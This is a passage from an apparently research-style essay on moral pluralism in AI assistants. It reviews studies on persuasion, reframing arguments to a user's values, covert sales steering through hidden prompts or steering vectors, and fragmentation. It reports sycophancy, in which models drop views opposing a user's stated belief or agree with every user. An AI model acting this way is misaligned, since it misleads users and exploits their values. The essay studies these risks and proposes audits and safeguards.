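or a third of everyone else. A rule about how to answer might do much better. Many secular people might support "When someone objects to an act because it would degrade the dead, respond to that objection in its own terms," since it doesn't require them to share the belief. Public input is therefore more likely to improve how a default discusses purity than to raise the weight it gives purity in its verdicts.

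Even a popular principle might not change the model's answers much. When *C3AI* came out, its authors knew of no study of how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. A developer who adopted the principle about the dead would have to check by asking the model questions like the woman's.

### The four options on the composting question

The table scores the revised default and the three kinds of pluralism, with today's harm-based default for comparison. The scores are judgments based on the evidence so far, since no study has compared all five on a question like this one. They assume that each option works roughly as its designers intend and that the woman tells a steerable model what she believes.

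The last column partly depends on what is being checked. Confirming that a steered model reaches the expected verdict is easy, but telling whether it reasoned from her belief is harder. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that in one domain, models had similar accuracy even when they differed greatly in how well their decision process followed an organization's values. Likewise, a model could advise the woman against composting her mother because it associates religious people with tradition, without reasoning from her belief.

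| Option | Is the purity view stated? | In its own terms? | Does she get usable advice? | Can anyone check the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm-based default | Rarely | No | Partly: the verdict is clear but doesn't address her objection | Yes, easily |
| Default revised by public input | If a principle calls for it | If the principle requires it | Probably, if the model follows the principle | Yes, one principle at a time |
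| Overton | Yes, if the window includes it | Sometimes: the model may restate it as harm | Partly: she sees the options but has to weigh them herself | Yes, if people who hold the view rate the reply |
| Distributional | In about one reply in five | Only if the model matches people's reasons as well as their verdicts | No: the answer depends on chance | Yes, but only over many replies and within each group |
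| Steerable | Yes | Usually, with some risk of caricature | Yes | With difficulty: it takes people who share her belief |

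## Manipulation through a known moral profile

A model that knows the woman regards her mother's body as sacred can give her better advice, but a company selling something to her could use the same knowledge to change her mind. How much this would help the company is uncertain. Current models are more persuasive than expert debaters without using a moral profile, and experiments on tailoring arguments to people's values or personalities have given small or conflicting results.

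### Arguing from someone else's values

Moral reframing means recasting an argument for a fixed conclusion in terms of the moral foundations its audience holds. It uses the same information as steering, but in the opposite direction. A steered model starts from the person's values, so its conclusion can change with them. A persuader who reframes picks the conclusion c first, then looks for the argument r that is most likely to work on someone with profile a:

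r* = the argument r that maximizes P(accepts c | r, a)

For example, a composting company might tell the woman that embalming fills a body with chemicals, while composting returns it to the earth untouched. A funeral home that sells burials might tell her that composting treats her mother like kitchen waste. Both pitches appeal to purity, so her profile would help either seller.

Reframing can be honest. A relative who sincerely favors composting might explain why it could be a reverent way to treat a body, and the woman might be glad to hear it. Reframing becomes manipulative when the persuader hides whose interests the argument serves, or doesn't care whether the reasons are good as long as they persuade her.

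### Purity appeals about the environment

The best-known experiment on purity comes from Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*. They had coders rate 51 online videos and 232 newspaper op-eds about the environment for each foundation. Harm was the most prominent theme in both sets and purity the least. They then recruited 308 Americans through Craigslist and randomly assigned each of them to read one of three texts:

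- a purity message about how contaminated the environment has become, with pictures of smog, garbage in a forest and someone drinking dirty water
- a harm message about the destruction people cause, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and cracked land
- a history of neckties

Participants who were more conservative scored 0.60 points higher on pro-environmental attitudes after the purity message than after the harm message, and 0.39 points higher than after the text about neckties. Their support for environmental laws and belief in global warming followed a similar pattern. Liberals' attitudes didn't differ significantly between the texts. After the purity message, the two groups' attitudes no longer differed significantly. Feelings of disgust partly accounted for the effect.

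The "conservatives" were fairly moderate. The figures describe someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, or 3.06 + 1.32 = 4.38 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint and 7 is extremely conservative. The purity message also involved harm, since contaminated water makes people ill.

Later results conflict. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) gave 705 Americans either a plain environmental message or one that added loyalty, authority or purity. None of the additions narrowed the political gap in people's intentions to conserve. The best estimate was that purity wording slightly widened the gap, though the confidence interval also allows for it closing about half the gap. The study had no harm message for comparison, so it didn't exactly repeat the original test.

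By contrast, *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) found that in a Turkish sample of 699 people, a purity message improved conservatives' attitudes and a care message did not. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated a different experiment, from *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, and found that appeals to conservative values didn't bridge the political divide.

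The largest test had more favorable results. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy among 31,324 US residents, and an appeal to binding foundations such as purity was among the most effective. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that the appeal led Republicans to take financial actions such as donating. But its text also aimed to create a sense of loss, so purity may not explain the whole effect.

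The conflict may arise partly because researchers in these experiments mostly guessed people's values from their politics. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked 3,455 participants across three experiments for their top moral value. Most liberals and most conservatives named care and compassion. That fits the questionnaire averages for moderate Americans, which are much higher for care than for purity. Conservatives may care more about purity than liberals do and still care most about harm.

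Matching the message to a person's actual top value helped modestly, but assuming the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024) found no gain from matching frames to the moral foundations that its 715 participants endorsed, although participants rated mismatched messages as less effective. Both results suggest that a wrong guess about someone's values hurts persuasion at least as much as a right guess helps it.

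Moral foundations are only one basis for matching messages to people. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 702 experiments that matched messages to people's goals, needs or values, and found an overall correlation of 0.20 between matching and persuasion. Matching probably works to some extent in general, even if the evidence for matching on purity is weak.

### Models that tailor their arguments

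To measure what tailoring adds, researchers need to compare the same model with and without a person's profile, but many studies make a different comparison. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a finding by Salvi and colleagues that personalization raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, which would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes that experiment as GPT-4 with demographic information outperforming human debaters. If the 81.2% comes from that comparison, it combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a human debater with GPT-4.

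*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* has a similar limit. Participants state their politics and describe a value that matters to them, and every model then writes arguments based on those answers. The only untailored text is a neutral one read by the control group, so the experiment can compare differently trained models but can't show how much the profile added to any model's persuasiveness.

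Studies that directly compare tailored and untailored messages disagree about how much tailoring increases persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. It contrasts this with large experiments published in 2025, in which personalization had only small effects and the amount of factual content mattered far more. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites another study in which GPT-4 did about as well as political campaign professionals, but aligning its messages with a persona added little on average.

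Misjudging a reader's moral profile can make a model's appeal less persuasive, as it can a human writer's. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that model-written donation appeals could outperform human-written ones, but concluded that personalization helps only when accurate and may otherwise backfire.

None of these experiments tailored arguments to a measured purity score. Oliver and colleagues write that a model's persuasive power depends on how well its moral framing fits its audience, but they cite research on human persuasion for this claim and didn't test it. Few studies have examined personalization itself, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one experiment that explicitly used it.

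Small experiments also can't settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two groups, a researcher needs roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If tailoring added 2 points on a 100-point scale and people's answers had a standard deviation of 20, that would be 16 × 400 / 4 = 1,600 people per group. A study with a few hundred participants could easily miss an effect that would matter to a company with millions of users.

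### Persuasion without a profile

Models' general persuasiveness is much better established. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's ratings compared with a neutral chat.

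| Persuader | Average shift in points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

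The researchers told the models to persuade with information, a strategy that needs no moral profile. Using it, the AI systems were significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. Because this result groups appeals to values with stories and listening, it can't show that values don't matter, but it is another reason to doubt that a profile adds much.

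The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. All the positions concerned public policy, and people may respond differently when deciding what to do with a parent's body. Facts probably matter less in that decision, so an appeal to values could matter more.

### How pluralistic design could help a persuader

**Stored profiles.** A profile that a user has written herself is more useful to a persuader than a guess. Suppose a purity appeal gains a seller 2 points with people who share the concern and loses 3 with people who don't. (Both figures are invented.) In the earlier example, 62% of devout people object to composting, so a seller who aimed the appeal at everyone devout would gain

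0.62 × 2 − 0.38 × 3 = 0.10

points on average, or almost nothing. A seller who could read which users regard the body as sacred would gain nearly the full 2 points with each of them. Letting users correct their profiles, which protects them from bad advice, also makes the profiles more valuable to anyone who wants to exploit them.

A single default with no stored profile avoids part of this risk, because a seller of water filters or dietary supplements would have no profile of the woman to use a year later. But it can't prevent tailoring within a conversation. Her question about composting already reveals what she cares about, and Simmons showed that models can adapt their moral arguments to what they are told about someone.

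A composting company could use a hidden system prompt to make a chatbot present a sales pitch as neutral advice. If the company used a steering vector instead, there would be no written instruction to find.

Replacing pluralism with one default wouldn't stop this manipulation, since a deployer can tell any model to promote a product. To prevent it, a developer would have to forbid deployers from changing how the model handles moral questions, and then the developer's own choices would reach everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies supplying persuasive systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access. Researchers could find a slanted default more easily than they could find thousands of private prompts, but an individual user would have no other version to compare it with.

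Coverage doesn't measure emphasis, so a deployer could slant an Overton-pluralistic reply without omitting any view. The reply might put the deployer's preferred view last, as if it resolved the others, or describe the woman's objection as "squeamishness".

The slant could be accidental. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated strongly with how persuasive it was. A writer can easily fill a paragraph about harm with facts on temperature, disease and land use, but will find few facts to list for the view that composting desecrates the body. If the same pattern holds for replies that list several views, the harm paragraph will persuade more people even when the writer meant to be fair. This is an extrapolation from political conversations, and nobody has tested it on this kind of reply.

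A single default is also slanted, since it favors one side completely, but readers can at least see which side. A list of views looks impartial, so readers may be less suspicious of it.

### Appeals that need no evidence of harm

A seller who says that composting human bodies defiles the dead can't be caught in a factual error, as he could be if he said that it spreads disease. This seems to make purity especially convenient for manipulation, and the history of people using disgust against minorities gives some support to this concern.

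The experiments offer only slight support for the concern about manipulation. Feinberg and Willer found that disgust partly explained their result, and in the Turkish study, the purity message had more effect on people who scored low or moderate on open-minded thinking. Purity appeals may work best on people who examine them least. But the Turkish finding was exploratory, and both studies were about pollution, which does a lot of harm, so they don't show how people respond to purity appeals about harmless things.

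There is better evidence that factual claims can be abused too. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Being able to check a claim protects people only if someone checks it, and few people do that during a conversation.

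Purity appeals may still be harder to undo. A researcher could test this by turning one group against human composting with a false claim about disease and another with a claim about defilement, then telling both groups that composting is safe. If only the first group changed its mind back, purity appeals would be more resistant to correction but not necessarily more manipulative, because someone who believes that composting desecrates a body has no reason to abandon that belief on learning that the process is safe.

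### Safeguards

Users should be able to see their own profile and any values a deployer has set. The woman could then discover that the composting company had told its chatbot to recommend composting. But disclosure may not make the chatbot less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect, though a label that revealed a sales goal might.

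People also can't rely on their impressions of a chatbot to judge whether it is persuading them. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which changing an agent's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently change donations. A user who feels no special trust in a chatbot could presumably still be persuaded by it.

A product could let the model read a user's moral profile when it advises her, but not when it is selling something, campaigning or trying to change her mind for someone else. This rule would be fairly easy to apply to advertisements but harder to apply to a funeral company's chatbot that both advises and sells. The safest choice there is probably to withhold the profile altogether. The model could still infer her values from the conversation, so the rule would mainly keep it from reusing what she said elsewhere.

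An outside auditor could create fictional users who differ only in their moral profile, ask the model the same question as each one, and compare the answers.

| What changes with the profile | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The verdict and the reasons | Steering |
| Neither | A fixed default |
| The reasons but not the verdict | Possible reframing |

Suppose a chatbot recommends composting to 88 of 100 fictional users who regard the body as sacred and to 90 of 100 who don't, but talks about cleanliness or sanctity with 70 of the first group and only 5 of the second. An auditor would have good reason to suspect that the chatbot started with the conclusion and then chose arguments to suit each user. The pattern isn't proof, because a correct factual answer should also be the same for everyone, and a model may reasonably explain it differently to different people.

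An auditor could quickly count moral language with a word list, as *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025) did to measure appeals to each foundation in persuasive texts written by models. A word list can't distinguish a respectful summary of the woman's belief from a sales pitch that exploits it, so people would still have to read a sample. Auditors would also need access to system prompts and steering vectors to find out who introduced the slant.

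Measuring whether a model persuades real people requires experiments, and the data from those experiments can be dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because conversations labeled with how much they persuaded people could help someone train a more persuasive model. Auditors could publish overall results and share the transcripts only under strict conditions.

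**Shorter, slower replies** have the best experimental support of the measures here. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to about the length and speed of human messages, the systems' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, roughly 30%, and they did no better than the coached debaters. That reduction is probably larger than a developer would achieve by deleting moral profiles, but the woman would still be talking to something about as persuasive as a champion debater. The limits would also slow down people who want detailed information, so they make more sense for sales and campaign chatbots than for a general assistant.

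## Fragmentation and the narrowing of what users see

People with different moral profiles could see different views even if nobody is trying to persuade them. Models leave out more views when they have information about a user's beliefs, and training models for different groups makes their answers diverge. A single default avoids some of this, but it gives everyone the same incomplete answer. The experiments so far don't show whether personalized assistants make people's moral views diverge over time.

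### Measuring fragmentation

Fragmentation means that users with different profiles get answers that share fewer facts, reasons and opposing views, and that the answers move further apart over time. To measure it, a researcher could list the distinct items in two users' replies and calculate

overlap = (items in both replies) / (items in either reply)

Two replies with four items each, two of them shared, have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33.

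Models' answers vary anyway, so even two users with the same profile would get somewhat different replies. The researcher should therefore subtract:

fragmentation = (overlap for same-profile pairs) − (overlap for different-profile pairs)

Suppose these overlaps are 0.80 and 0.60 in January, and 0.80 and 0.45 in July. Fragmentation has grown from 0.20 to 0.35. If both had fallen by the same amount, the model would just have become less consistent.

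Overlap doesn't measure how much each user sees. Two people who both hear only that composting harms no one have an overlap of 1, so a study of fragmentation also needs to measure coverage. Narrowing is a fall in coverage, and it can happen with or without fragmentation. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that studies of coverage don't discuss which topics models leave out, so purity could disappear from the answers without anyone noticing.

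### When a model knows what the user believes

The most direct evidence of narrowing comes from Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and everyday moral conflicts. Their evaluation method, PluralEval, has four steps:

1. Split the comments in a thread into single opinions.
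2. Group similar opinions and summarize each group as one view.
3. Ask a model to list several plausible opinions, such as ten, in one reply.
4. Have a language model judge which of the thread's views the reply contains.

When the researchers included a user's belief in the request, models covered systematically fewer views, and the missing views were ones that opposed the user's. This is worrying because the request explicitly asked for a range of opinions. Someone who mentions a belief and then asks an ordinary question might get even fewer views, though the experiment didn't test that.

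Models also became worse at judging what other people think when a user revealed a belief. In an extra check that Mundada and colleagues ran for their reviewers, GPT-4.1 picked which of two opinions about an everyday conflict had more votes on Reddit. Its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2%, which is nearly a quarter of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. A woman who says that composting would degrade her mother might get a distorted picture of how many people agree with her.

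The automated judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs. Its errors were mostly lenient, accepting an opinion that was related to the right one but subtly different. The researchers argue that this affects all models alike, so their comparisons still hold. But leniency is a problem for purity, because the judge might count a remark about upset relatives as covering the desecration view.

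Wu and Bodhwani also point out that a benchmark can only measure coverage of the views its data collection captures. If nobody in a Reddit thread mentions desecration, omitting it doesn't lower a model's score.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* points out that matching a population's spread of views doesn't prevent this narrowing. Suppose that 20% of users say composting is wrong, 80% say it isn't, and the model agrees with each of them. Taken together, its answers match the population's split exactly, but no user sees an opposing view.

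The same paper cites an explanation by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia of how training produces this agreement. In their account, training pushes a model toward agreement if, among the replies it might give before training, those that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than those that don't. This holds even if no one wanted a model that flatters people.

### Models that move apart

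Steering can also change what a model says to people who have revealed nothing about themselves. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, adapted four small models to 13 American demographic groups, using answers to Pew opinion surveys. One method named the group in the prompt. The most effective method was Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer one reply to another. Here, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer.

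The figures below cover new questions on which groups' most common answers differed.

| Method | Model for that group gives its most common answer | Models for other groups give it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Training created a gap of nearly 13 points between initially identical models, compared with 2 points from naming the group in the prompt. This doesn't prove that prompts are safe, because the prompt contained only a demographic label, whereas the trained models had learned from thousands of examples. A detailed value setting could have a larger effect. The study also compared positions rather than the facts and reasons behind them, and none of the 13 groups was religious.

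Zhao and colleagues found that adapting the models also changed how much they flattered users or gave in to them, in ways that differed by group. The test questions contained no demographic information, so the models weren't responding to who was asking. Training a model for devout users could likewise change how readily it gives in on factual questions unrelated to religion.

A single default in every product wouldn't rule out fragmentation either, because people can choose between products. According to *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), models could drift apart over time if three conditions hold:

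- political identity affects which model people choose
- feedback from each audience changes its model in lasting ways that go beyond the examples used for the update
- people notice the differences and choose accordingly

In the paper's experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Politics predicted participants' choices even when they were paid for accurate answers, and 71% went back to a model they had preferred before.

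Such a drift might begin with two models that both call composting wrong in 20% of their answers. One model's audience rewards a rate of 30%, the other's rewards a rate of 10%, and each update moves a model halfway toward its audience's preferred rate. After one update the models are at 25% and 15%, and after two they are at 27.5% and 12.5%. If the audiences stayed the same, the gap would level off at 20 points. If the growing gap led more people to switch to the model they agreed with, the audiences would also move apart and the gap could keep growing.

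### Five days of personalized advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied how personalization affects people over several days. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had 992 participants discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- **Control:** the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next.
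- **Memory:** it received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations.
- **Survey:** it received a description of the participant, which a model had written from a long intake questionnaire.

The questionnaire included a 20-question version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so chatbots in the survey condition had some information about participants' purity concerns. But participants answered it only once, before the conversations, so the study can't show whether anyone's moral profile changed or whether people with different profiles became more different. The researchers also didn't compare the content of the advice that different participants received.

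Most of the effects they did measure were too small to detect. Personalization didn't significantly change how close people felt to the chatbot, how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it, or how much they regretted sharing information. Participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, whether or not it was personalized. This is mild evidence against the idea that personalization quickly gives a chatbot special influence over people. However, the researchers had planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations and ended up with about 330, so they could easily have missed smaller effects.

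The number of personal details people shared grew faster in the memory condition than in the control condition, which would give a personalized model more to tailor its answers to. People in both conditions also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. If this drop is real, it matters for purity disputes, because a brother who disagrees is one of the best sources of opposing views. But the study had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so it can't show that the conversations caused the drop. Answering without a user profile by default wouldn't prevent the drop, since it also appeared in the control group.

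Flattery may do more damage than personalization. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts, and one by Ibrahim and colleagues in which it made human company less satisfying over time. They warn that a chatbot that knows someone's worldview and also flatters them could combine both effects, but didn't test such a chatbot.

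### What one default removes

A single default can make people write more alike, including about what they hold sacred. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 880,000 texts and found that variety in writing complexity declined in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release. Other causes may have contributed, and the decline in the abstracts had begun before the release.

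The researchers also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They report that this reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%, but when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%. The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, according to an automated similarity score.

The most relevant data on purity come from 3,641 texts by people who had also completed a moral questionnaire. In the original texts, people with higher purity scores used more religion words, and purity scores were also linked to the use of family and sanctity words. After the rewriting, the links to religion and family words remained (the correlation with religion words was 0.21 both before and after), but the one to sanctity words was no longer statistically significant.

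That fits a pattern in which models keep the topic of religion but lose some of the language of sacredness. The woman asking about composting has not mentioned religion, so she might lose more than a churchgoer would. If she asked a model to polish an email to her brother, it could change "It would defile her" to "I'm not comfortable with this," and he would learn that she is upset but not why.

The result is weaker than it sounds, though, because a correlation can lose significance through a very small change. The correlation between loyalty and words about friends, for example, lost significance when it fell from 0.075 to 0.060. Better evidence that rewriting weakens moral signals comes from classifiers that predicted people's moral concerns from their writing. Their average F1 score across all the foundations fell from 0.640 to 0.578 after the rewriting. Guessing would score 0.521, so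 the rewriting removed about half of the usable signal.

Sourati and colleagues tested only general-purpose models that have since been replaced, and gave them neutral instructions. A model set to the writer's own moral profile might preserve her language better or exaggerate it, as models role-playing conservatives exaggerated purity.

### The sister and the brother

Suppose the woman and her brother each ask an assistant about composting. A full answer would contain two facts (the process turns the body into soil, and it is safe) and the five views from the invented survey. The table compares four ways of answering them.

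| Arrangement | The sister hears | The brother hears | Overlap | Views each hears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each assistant follows its user's values | Soil, desecration, mother's wishes | Soil, safe, no harm, good for the earth | 0.17 | 2 of 5 |
| One harm-based default | Soil, safe, no harm | The same | 1.00 | 1 of 5 |
| One assistant sets out every view | Both facts and all five views | The same | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
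| Each follows its user's values and adds the other's main reason | Soil, desecration, mother's wishes, no harm | Soil, safe, no harm, good for the earth, desecration | 0.50 | 3 of 5 |

With separately steered assistants, the sister doesn't even learn that the process is safe, and neither hears the other's main reason. If they then consult an assistant that sets out every view, both can see what they disagree about. They should ask it before stating their own beliefs, since the PluralEval results suggest it might otherwise leave out some opposing views.

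Steerable pluralism therefore raises the risk of fragmentation most, and Overton pluralism lowers it as long as the user's profile doesn't affect which views appear. Distributional pluralism would also give the siblings different answers most of the time. The chance that both hear the same view is

0.45² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.30

But these differences are random. They don't depend on the siblings' profiles and wouldn't grow over time, so they don't count as fragmentation unless the model also starts agreeing with what each person says.

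A developer could combine steering with a guaranteed minimum of opposing views. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends something similar, arguing that personalization without limits could erode the shared knowledge that public debate needs, and that training on averaged preferences carries an opposite risk. For example, a model could list the main views before it reads the user's profile, then use the profile only to decide which one to develop. The list would protect against narrowing, and the sister would still get advice that starts from her belief.

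The closest combination researchers have tested is PlurPO, a training method that uses pluralism to reduce flattery. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), it made a model less sycophantic on all four datasets. One dataset describes each conflict twice, once from each person's side, much as the siblings would. A flattering model tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong. The PlurPO model did this less often than any of the alternatives, and it didn't blame both narrators noticeably more often.

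A test like this can't be applied directly to steered answers, because faithful steering would give the siblings opposite verdicts, and a scorer that looked only at the verdicts would count that as flattery. The two answers don't contradict each other if each says whose view it follows. A better test would recruit pairs of relatives who disagree, give each pair one of the four arrangements, and then ask each person to explain the other's reasons. If both could do this, steering wouldn't have cut them off from each other, even if neither had changed their mind.
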